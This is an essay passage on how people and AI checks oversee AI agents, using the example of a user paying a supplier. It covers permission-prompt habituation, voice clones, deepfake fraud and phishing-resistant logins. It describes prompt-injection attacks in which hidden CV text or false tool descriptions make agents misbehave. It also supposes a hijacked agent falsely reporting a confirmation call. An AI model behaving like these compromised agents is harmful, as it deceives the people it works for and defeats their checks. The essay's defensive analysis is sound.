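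Dismissing everyday notices can make people pay less attention to security warnings. For *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman online and dismiss a notice about their score after each one. Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notice, and others saw it after the fifteenth. Those who had already dismissed 14 notices paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, although they had not seen it before. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notices, and the researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause. Each similar box Nora dismisses on her phone can therefore make her less attentive to her payment prompt, so the prompt should look different from those boxes.

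### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code used to prompt users to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed.

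The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
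| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The counts are consistent, since 937 − 800 and 143 − 6 both give 137, the number of commands that both the tester and auto mode stopped. Another 110 got past both.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5 percent of those it missed (6 of 116). The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize as dangerous too. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, compared with 937 by auto mode alone.

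The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear, so part of the decline may reflect differences between people with short and long sessions. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

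Readers have good reason to be cautious about the exact figures, because Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the article announcing the new default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

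The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing in the study could do real damage. In the 2007 bank study, customers who used their own accounts were more careful than those who played a role. Software developers describe a similar difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 practitioners, and 82.2 percent of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People probably catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands on systems they care about, but the experiment didn't measure how many more. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

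Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked during the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Auto mode probably didn't get its score that way, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

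### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't show whether they read the prompts. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many don't, and may well be right that they don't. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, almost the same as someone who approves everything without looking. To tell whether people are careless, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous, as they did in the experiment.

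Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Anthropic concludes that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users objected to each step independently, and as often as they refuse single requests, they would reject about 39 percent of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. The figure shows that people are willing to say no to an agent, but Anthropic's article doesn't report a test of whether they would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

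Some people approve a request because they can't tell what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, which may overlap with those 31, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

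According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. These sessions don't count towards the approval rate, because no prompt appears. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have at some point switched the checks off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

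People describe themselves as more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 percent said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for such requests is a sensible way to handle frequent prompts, which one interviewee described by complaining that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But it works only if people can recognise a dangerous request at a glance, and most of Anthropic's testers approved one that was meant to be obvious.

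Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If Nora's agent learned from her taps that she always approves payments, it might stop asking, and an attacker would no longer need her approval. An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose, as when someone with a stolen password keeps sending login prompts until the owner accepts one.

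### When the agent itself misleads

Someone working with a hijacked agent may have chances to notice something wrong long before any approval prompt appears. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do. Their 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the agent to overrate a candidate. In another, a false tool description made it add $10 to the price of a rival taxi service. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

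Every participant received one of three warnings. In the group that saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something and 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack. A small reminder next to each of the agent's replies raised the share who noticed to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 percent. These percentages probably count tasks rather than people, because the paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed an attack, which is a higher share than in any of the three groups. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, 101, 103 and 99 in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

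The low rates may not reflect carelessness, because participants who never looked up the rival's real fare couldn't tell that the agent had raised it. The researchers asked people what they had noticed but didn't measure whether they would have refused an action, so the 8.6 percent isn't comparable with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment.

Technical experts did no better than other participants. In the disclaimer group, they noticed 6.8 percent of the attacks, compared with 9.6 percent for everyone else, and their rates were also lower with the other two warnings. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, no expert noticed anything. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take the process behind it for granted. With groups of this size, the differences could be due to chance,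 so it is safer to conclude that expertise didn't help than that it did harm. Participants who rated themselves good at spotting problems with AI also did no better, noticing 8.0 percent of the attacks compared with 8.9 percent for less confident participants. Those who noticed an attack had trusted AI systems somewhat less from the beginning.

Warnings sometimes made people trust the agent more. Many participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack reported more trust afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them, but it was meant to make them check for danger themselves. Approval prompts could falsely reassure Nora in the same way. If her agent always asks before it pays, she may feel that someone has already checked the payment, even though only she could have checked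 it.

Interrupting people with an alert helped most when they could check the agent's work quickly. In the cover-letter task, where an odd spelling was visible on the page, the alert raised the share who noticed the attack from 6.3 to 40 percent. For a web search with invented sources, the share rose from 9.8 to 50 percent. The alert helped much less with the travel prices (7.9 to 15 percent) and with an email agent that leaked private information and deleted the evidence (9.3 to 15 percent). To catch these two attacks, participants had to look for information that wasn't in front of them. A real system would also have to detect suspicious output before it could interrupt anyone at the right moment.

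### What a better prompt costs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether people make better decisions when a prompt tells them more. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. In one example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file with a harmless name and asks to send that file.

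| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

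Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the plausible effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several connected steps, whether or not the information was arranged this way.

The best prompt took people about 17 seconds longer than the short description. The extra time is worthwhile for Nora if she approves three payments a week, but a developer who handles 100 prompts a day would spend another 28 minutes on them and would probably stop reading well before the end. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only when there are few of them.

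The participants also expected trouble more than Nora would, because half of the requests were unsafe. With the short description, they stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests, over three times the share stopped in Anthropic's experiment, where a single dangerous command appeared among ordinary ones. The tasks and the people also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to rarity. But Nora will rarely see an attack, so a study with many attacks will overstate how well any prompt would work for her.

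### Fewer and better-timed prompts

If people tire, asking them less often can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and the safest policy sends people fewer requests than it could. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that cutting the number of prompts raises the share of dangerous commands a person catches from 5 to 17 percent. The person then catches more dangerous commands overall as long as the remaining prompts include more than 29 percent of them (5 divided by 17). This assumes that the number of prompts accounts for the whole difference in catch rates, and neither the model nor Anthropic's experiment tested a shorter list of prompts on real people.

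*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily help people block unwanted actions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions.

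The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what came up. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through did so automatically. Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Still, seeing fewer prompts did little to make people stricter about the ones that remained. Some of the actions were also cheap and arguably useful, and a person who wants a lounge pass hasn't made a mistake by approving it. Yan's participants faced an overeager agent, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated a request that served an attacker.

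Agents can also reduce prompts by asking the user to approve a whole plan. Some already do this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A plan lets the user judge the agent's overall approach, which a single command rarely reveals. But Nora's agent would present the same plan with or without the attacker's email: find the invoice, check the amount and pay the supplier. The false account number appears only once the agent has read her mail. She would need a second prompt just before the payment, when all the details are known.

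Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred several confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. But people may prefer a schedule that doesn't help them catch attacks.

Designers can also make a rare prompt harder to dismiss. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues developed dialogs that briefly hold back the risky choice and highlight the most important information. Changing a warning's appearance from time to time helps too. In the three-week experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, people who saw varying warnings remained much more likely to heed them. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 percent improvement. But if the real prompt looks different every week, an attacker's unfamiliar imitation won't seem strange. The designer could keep the prompt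 in one protected place and vary only how it highlights the details, but these experiments didn't test warnings against imitations.

For such a prompt, the software could compare the payment with Nora's earlier ones and warn her only if the supplier's account number has changed. The warning would be rare and quick to understand. But suppliers sometimes change banks, so she would still have to find out whether this one had, and the obvious way is to phone and ask.

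## Does a callback or a familiar voice prove identity?

The attacker's email also gives a phone number for questions about the new account. If Nora calls it, the attacker or an accomplice will answer and confirm the change. The call can't verify the change because the person who wrote the email also chose the number.

Nora could instead call the number on the contract she signed with the supplier. A callback to a number already on file reaches whoever controls that line at the moment. An attacker who can only send emails doesn't control it, so the call would probably expose this fraud. The call doesn't show who is speaking, though, and it helps only if Nora asks the right question. If she reads out the new account number and asks whether it's correct, a busy receptionist may just say yes. It's safer for Nora to ask the supplier for the account number and compare it with the payment order.

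A callback can fail even when Nora dials the right number. An attacker who gets into the supplier's phone account can forward its calls to another phone. In a SIM swap, the attacker persuades a mobile company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The criminal group Scattered Spider has used SIM swaps, according to a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). Both methods require the attacker to take over a phone line as well as send an email, so the callback still makes the fraud harder.

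Changing the contact record is much easier. If Nora's agent updates her address book from her mail, an attacker may be able to replace the supplier's real phone number just by emailing a new one beforehand. Nora would then call the number on file and reach the attacker. She can prevent this by calling the old number to confirm any change, and by not letting the agent edit the list she uses for callbacks.

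### Recognising a voice

A familiar voice may not prove who is speaking, though Nora has spoken to the supplier's bookkeeper many times and may assume it does. Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested a similar assumption in encrypted phone apps. These apps show each caller a short code, and the two callers read their codes to each other. If a man in the middle is relaying the call, the codes won't match. But this attacker can hide the mismatch by imitating the speaker's voice and replacing the spoken code with the one the listener expects.

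Thirty participants listened to three sentences by one speaker and then judged whether other recordings came from the same person. They accepted a computer-converted imitation 51 percent of the time, and spoken codes assembled from the speaker's recorded words 78 percent of the time. They accepted the speaker's real voice, played with different background noise, only 55 percent of the time. Most participants were not native English speakers, and they heard only one or two samples of each attack, so the figures are rough.

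People find it harder to recognise a speaker from a short sample of speech. Shirvanian and Saxena cite earlier experiments in which people recognised a speaker 31 percent of the time from the word "hello", 66 percent from a full sentence and 98 percent from a passage of two and a half minutes. A spoken "yes" to a payment is about as short as "hello", so it is also hard to recognise the speaker from it.

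Voice cloning has improved since then. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone 220 voices and had 304 people compare pairs of clips. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners in each study thought they were hearing the same person.

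| Study | Two real recordings of one person | A real recording and an imitation | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirvanian and Saxena | 55% | 51% or 78%, depending on the method | 18% |
| Barrington and colleagues (medians) | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh | 69% | 59% | 26% |

Listeners accepted real voices at very different rates in the two newer studies, probably because the studies used different kinds of recordings. Barrington and colleagues used clips that each speaker had recorded for a single project, while Tang and Groh compared clips from different interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh took both clips from the same recording, listeners accepted 91 percent of the pairs. In both studies, listeners accepted clones roughly 85 percent as often as the real person.

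Nora can't solve this by being more suspicious. Tang and Groh's listeners already rejected 31 percent of the genuine pairs, so a stricter listener would hang up on many real callers. Listening for signs of a machine doesn't work well either. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people correctly identified AI voices 61 percent of the time and real voices 67 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't make them better at telling those voices from real ones.

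Nora may judge a voice more accurately if she knows the bookkeeper well. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners didn't name the speaker correctly in 78 percent of judgments. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite suggests that people match familiar voices more accurately, but neither study shows how much familiarity helps against a clone.

Software may not do better than people. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's automatic voice check would accept cloned voices as the customer's if its developers had trained it only on who made each recording, though they didn't test any bank's system. They propose also training such software on listeners' judgments, so that it can flag clones that people would hear as someone else. This would add a layer of defence but do little about the clones that people accept.

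### The video meeting at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. He sent the fraudsters 200 million Hong Kong dollars ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The South China Morning Post reports that the money went to five accounts over a week, and that Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

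The employee treated the meeting as confirmation of the message. But the person who sent the message had also arranged the meeting, so joining it was like calling the phone number in Nora's email. The apparent colleagues on screen added no independent evidence because they came from the same source.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says the police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage and recordings of the executive's voice. The meeting involved no real interaction, and the fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), all 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January. The Macao Government says the employees realised what had happened only when they communicated with headquarters. If they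 had done so before the first transfer, through a contact they already had, they would probably have lost nothing.

The Hong Kong police advise asking a caller to turn their head and watching for anything odd. This would probably have exposed a recording, but it is a poor rule against software that animates a face live, because such software keeps improving. People also miss faults in plain view. Shirvanian and Saxena showed participants a one-minute video in which part of the sound no longer matched the speaker's lips, and only two noticed.

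A long video meeting does not prove the caller's identity either. In May 2024, an employee of another company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, who told the employee to transfer almost 4 million Hong Kong dollars.

### Imitation in writing

Colleagues often confirm things by text message, where there is no voice or face to judge. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people recognise a friend in writing. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, someone they know and an impostor claiming to be that person. When all the players were human, interrogators picked the real person in 17 of 30 rounds.

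The researchers then built an AI system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations over about ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played without being told that an AI was involved. When the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

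Neither result differs statistically from chance. If the interrogators had tossed a coin each time, a split of 7 to 3 or wider, in either direction, would occur in 34 percent of sets of ten rounds, and a split of 13 to 7 or wider in 26 percent of sets of twenty. The usual 5 percent threshold would require splits of at least 9 to 1 and 15 to 5. But this doesn't show that the AI was as convincing as the author. The second result is compatible with friends recognising him anywhere from 43 to 82 percent of the time, so they may have been guessing or may have been quite good at recognising him.

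The rules also kept interrogators from using their best method, which was to ask about shared experiences. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Nora could ask a colleague that kind of question. One exchange in the study hints that it would help. A participant recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't follow up on the reference.

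Other conditions make it hard to say how well the AI would do elsewhere. The author had to answer two chats at once when he played against it, which may have made him seem less like himself. The interrogators also knew that one player was an impostor, while someone who gets a routine message from a colleague has no such warning. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Some had noticed repeated phrases or too many emojis.

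In earlier studies, people could usually tell someone they knew from an AI imitation. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's messages to generate imitations of the volunteer's replies. Seven acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but five strangers who had only a basic profile ranked some imitations at least as highly as the real reply. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had 114 participants chat for three minutes with someone they knew or with an AI posing as that person. Participants believed they were talking to the real person in 44 percent of chats with the best AI and 71 percent of chats with the real person.

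The newer result is consistent with these studies, because the author also beat his imitation, but in too few rounds to be sure. All three studies used models that were small or are now old, so they probably underestimate what an attacker could do today. To imitate someone, an attacker mainly needs a collection of their messages, and one who takes over Nora's agent can read her mailbox. A question about a shared memory is therefore useful only if she has never written about the answer.

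### Help desks

A help-desk worker usually doesn't know the caller and so can't identify them by voice or style. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says it lost control of its network this way. Its lawsuit against Cognizant, which ran its help desk, alleges that criminals phoned on 11 August 2023, asked for login details and received them. According to The Record, Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without properly verifying their identity.

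Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one of three partial transcripts in the lawsuit. The caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the worker offers to provide one. Cognizant denies responsibility and says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services and that it performed them reasonably.

According to Insurance Journal, the workers could have asked for an employee number or a manager's name. These questions would stop a lazy attacker, but many people inside and outside a company can find the answers. Calling the employee back at the phone number on file would be better, as would visiting someone in the office who knows the employee.

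A weak help desk can also let attackers past a strong login. The FBI (2025) says in its copy of the joint advisory that Scattered Spider members posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move the second login factor to a device the criminals controlled. The criminals could then log in without any fault in the login system.

Companies have begun to give this work to AI. In March 2026, Meta introduced a support assistant that could reset Instagram passwords, as The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports. Attackers used it to take over accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The total may be somewhat high, since Meta says its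 figure for Nebraska could include owners who accessed their own accounts.

It isn't clear that anyone had to persuade the assistant. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) instead states that the tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to compare the email address in the request with the one on file. The system therefore sent reset links to addresses that didn't belong to the account holders. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security (2026) that support bots are as eager to help as human staff and just as open to trickery.

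Either way, ordinary code that the assistant can't bypass should make the comparison. Meta switched the tool off and said it would fix this check before bringing it back.

The attackers could reset passwords but couldn't log in to accounts with a second login factor. A help desk that also replaces the second factor removes this protection. No single conversation, with a person or an AI, should be enough to replace everything an account holder uses to log in.

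### When an agent is on the line

Nora may also have her agent make the callback, and the agent then reports that the supplier has confirmed the new account. The agent may have taken the phone number from the attacker's email. Even if it called the right number, the other party's words may contain a prompt injection. An agent that the attacker already controls could report a confirmation without making the call.

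An agent's callback counts as evidence only if code outside the model chooses the number from a protected list and places the call. The code should also compare the account number the supplier gives with the one in the payment order. The agent can hold the conversation, but its summary of the call shouldn't be enough to release money.

The supplier may also have an agent answering its phone. That agent's answer could be more reliable than a receptionist's if it reads the account number from the supplier's accounting system, but if it tends to agree with callers, it may confirm whatever number it hears. Two agents could then approve a false account without anyone at either firm knowing about the call. Nora's side can reduce this risk by asking for the number and never supplying it.

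A callback to Nora can fail for a different reason: her agent answers her calls. If her bank finds the payment unusual and phones her, it ends up asking the agent that ordered the payment whether the payment is genuine. The phone was a separate channel when the agent had access only to her mail and bank account, but not after she let it answer her calls. If the agent speaks in a copy of her voice, the bank may not realise that it isn't talking to her.

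Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that platforms may need a way to verify that an AI agent has permission to act for a person. With such a system, the bank would know that it had reached Nora's agent. It would still have to ask Nora about the payment, so the bank's calls should bypass the agent and ring on her phone.

### Code words, meetings and second approvers

The Hong Kong police recommend agreeing on a secret code word in advance, according to IFEC (2025), the city's investor education council. They also suggest speaking to the caller in another language to see how the caller reacts, but AI systems now handle many languages. A code word is a better test because it works however good the imitation is.

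Anyone who hears a code word can reuse it, and like a one-time code, it can't stop a relay or show which payment the speaker is approving. Nora and her colleague Tom each need their own word to give, because if they shared one, a caller posing as Nora could ask Tom for it and then use it to pose as Tom to her. They should choose the words in person, replace them after use and keep them out of their mail and away from the agent.

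With these precautions, a code word works well for an urgent, unexpected call between two people who know each other. It works less well for a supplier's office, where several people would have to share the word and someone would eventually write it down.

Meeting in person is the strongest of these checks because a cloned voice or face doesn't help an attacker who has to sit across a table from someone who knows the real person. Meetings are too slow for every invoice, but one meeting can support many later checks. If Nora visits the supplier once and writes down its account and phone numbers, she has a record that doesn't depend on any email. A help desk can similarly require employees who have lost all their login factors to come to the office. If a manager may vouch for them by phone instead, the help desk again has to judge identity by voice.

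The police also advise verifying transfer requests through multiple channels, but this helps only if the attacker didn't supply those channels. In the Arup fraud, the fraudsters controlled the email, video and instant messages. One call to headquarters on a known number would have been a better check than all three.

A second approver needs independent evidence for the same reason. Suppose Tom must also approve any payment to a new account. If Nora forwards him the email and says she has checked it, he will probably agree, and his approval adds little, like the extra signatures at Bybit. His approval is worth more if he phones the supplier himself, using the number in the signed contract rather than the one in Nora's address book. The call takes a few minutes, but he won't have to make it often because suppliers rarely change their bank accounts.

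## Which login methods resist a fake verifier?

Nora can't phone her bank every time she logs in, so the bank asks for something it can check automatically, such as a password, a code from her phone or a passkey. Suppose a link takes her to a copy of the bank's website, run by an attacker who has the real site open at the same time. The attacker can try to pass whatever she gives the copy on to the bank. Whether this works depends on her login method.

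| Method | What passes between Nora and the bank | Can a fake site relay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The secret itself | Yes, and the attacker can use it until she changes it |
| One-time code | A number that works once and soon expires | Yes, if the attacker uses it in time |
| Push approval | A tap on "yes" in an app on her phone | It doesn't have to, because she approves the attacker's login on the real site by mistake |
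| Push with number matching | A number from the login page, which she types into the app | Yes, because the fake site can display the real number |
| Passkey or security key | A signature that is valid for one website and one login | No |

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that typing a code into a page doesn't tie the code to the session the person meant to use it for. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used without a second factor, which makes guessing harder, but a fake site can collect a long password as easily as a short one. A password manager is more useful because it normally fills in a password only on the site where Nora saved it. But if nothing appears on the fake page, she may assume the software has failed and type the password herself.

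One-time codes prevent replay, in which a thief records a used code and tries it again, because the service accepts each code only once. They don't prevent relay, in which the attacker forwards a code to the service before it has been used. NIST allows up to ten minutes to complete a login with a code sent to a phone, and software that forwards the code immediately needs only seconds.

Criminals can rent such software. One service, Tycoon 2FA, sent phishing messages to more than 500,000 organisations a month and accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025, according to Microsoft figures reported by CyberScoop. These figures count attempts, not compromised accounts. Tycoon 2FA captured session tokens as well as passwords (Microsoft, 2026). A session token is a string that keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who has one can use the account without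 logging in. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in March 2026, but it later partly recovered.

### How the browser ties a signature to a website

NIST defines phishing resistance as a login protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. A method that works only if that person notices a wrong address therefore doesn't qualify.

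Passkeys and security keys (small devices that hold login keys) meet this definition through WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with cryptographic keys. When Nora sets up a passkey, her phone creates a pair of keys for the bank's domain. The phone keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one. Each login then works like this:

1. The bank's page sends the browser a new random number, called a challenge, and names the domain whose key it wants to use.
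2. The browser checks that the page belongs to that domain. If it doesn't, the browser refuses the request.
3. The browser adds the page's actual address to the data that the phone will sign.
4. The phone finds the key for the domain and asks Nora for her fingerprint or PIN.
5. The phone signs the data, which covers the challenge, the address and the domain.
6. The bank checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

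A fake site can't use Nora's key for the bank. Her phone has no key for the fake site's own domain, and the browser blocks the site from requesting a key for the bank's domain. The browser compares addresses character by character, so it would treat the fake Bank of the West page, which has two v's in place of the w, as an unrelated site.

NIST calls this method verifier name binding, because it ties the response to the website's name. NIST also accepts channel binding, which ties the response to one encrypted connection. If an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate, the digital document that browsers use to confirm a site's name, the attacker might pass for the bank under name binding, but channel binding would still make the response useless on the attacker's own connection to the bank. US government smart cards use channel binding, and NIST considers it more secure, but both methods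 count as phishing-resistant.

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the final NIST standard, set out three levels of assurance:

| Level | What the person has to prove | Phishing resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of at least one login factor | Not required |
| 2 | Control of two different factors | The service must offer it as an option |
| 3 | Control of two different factors, including a cryptographic key that can't leave its device | Required |

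At level 2, a service can offer passkeys and still let people log in with a password and a code. Level 3 rules out passkeys that sync between devices through a cloud account, because their keys can be copied. The standard covers logins to US government systems, so it doesn't bind Nora's bank, but she can use the levels to judge what the bank offers.

Even a level 3 login protects only the moment of logging in. Malicious software on Nora's computer could steal the session token afterwards, and her agent could misuse a session that she opened correctly.

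### Push requests that nobody asked for

An attacker with Nora's password can keep trying to log in on the real site until she accepts one of the push requests. NIST calls this an authentication fatigue attack.

This attack falls outside NIST's definition of phishing, which earlier versions of the standard called "verifier impersonation". In a phishing attack, someone poses as the bank to deceive Nora. Here the attacker is posing as Nora to the real bank, which sends the request through its own app and receives her answer. Checking the bank's identity therefore wouldn't reveal the attack.

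Number matching displays a number on the login page that Nora has to type into the app. If she isn't logging in, she has no number to type, so she can't approve a request just to make the requests stop. NIST's current standard no longer accepts push logins in which a person compares two numbers and taps to approve, because people tap without comparing them. Letting people pick the number from a short list isn't enough either, because someone who taps at random on a list of three approves one false request in three.

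Number matching stops users from approving push logins blindly, but it doesn't make those logins phishing-resistant. A fake login page can display the number from the real one, and a caller posing as the user's bank can read it out to the user.

The service can also limit how many requests it sends, as NIST recommends. This makes it harder to flood customers with requests, but an attacker who sends one request at a plausible moment stays under any reasonable limit. An attacker may also send one request to each of many customers. If one in 500 approves, an attacker who sends 50,000 requests gets into 100 accounts.

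### When the login page is real

Televisions and printers are awkward to type on, so many services let people log in with a phone or computer instead. The television displays a short code, the user enters it on the service's website, and the television gets access. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts such a login and persuades someone else to enter the code. The victim logs in on the real website, but the attacker's device gets access.

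A passkey doesn't prevent this. It confirms that Nora is on the real website, but not which device her approval will let in. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan) explains that nothing technical connects the two devices, so the user has to judge where the request came from. The genuine login page makes a fraudulent request more convincing.

Device-code phishing grew quickly in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, cites the security company Push Security's finding that the number of phishing pages using this method had increased about 37.5-fold. The login company Okta cites Push Security for a 15-fold increase since the start of the year in such attacks on Microsoft 365 users. The two figures measure different things, and a large multiple can come from a small starting number. Microsoft's review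 of first-quarter email threats still described device-code phishing as an emerging technique that had not reached the scale of the main trends.

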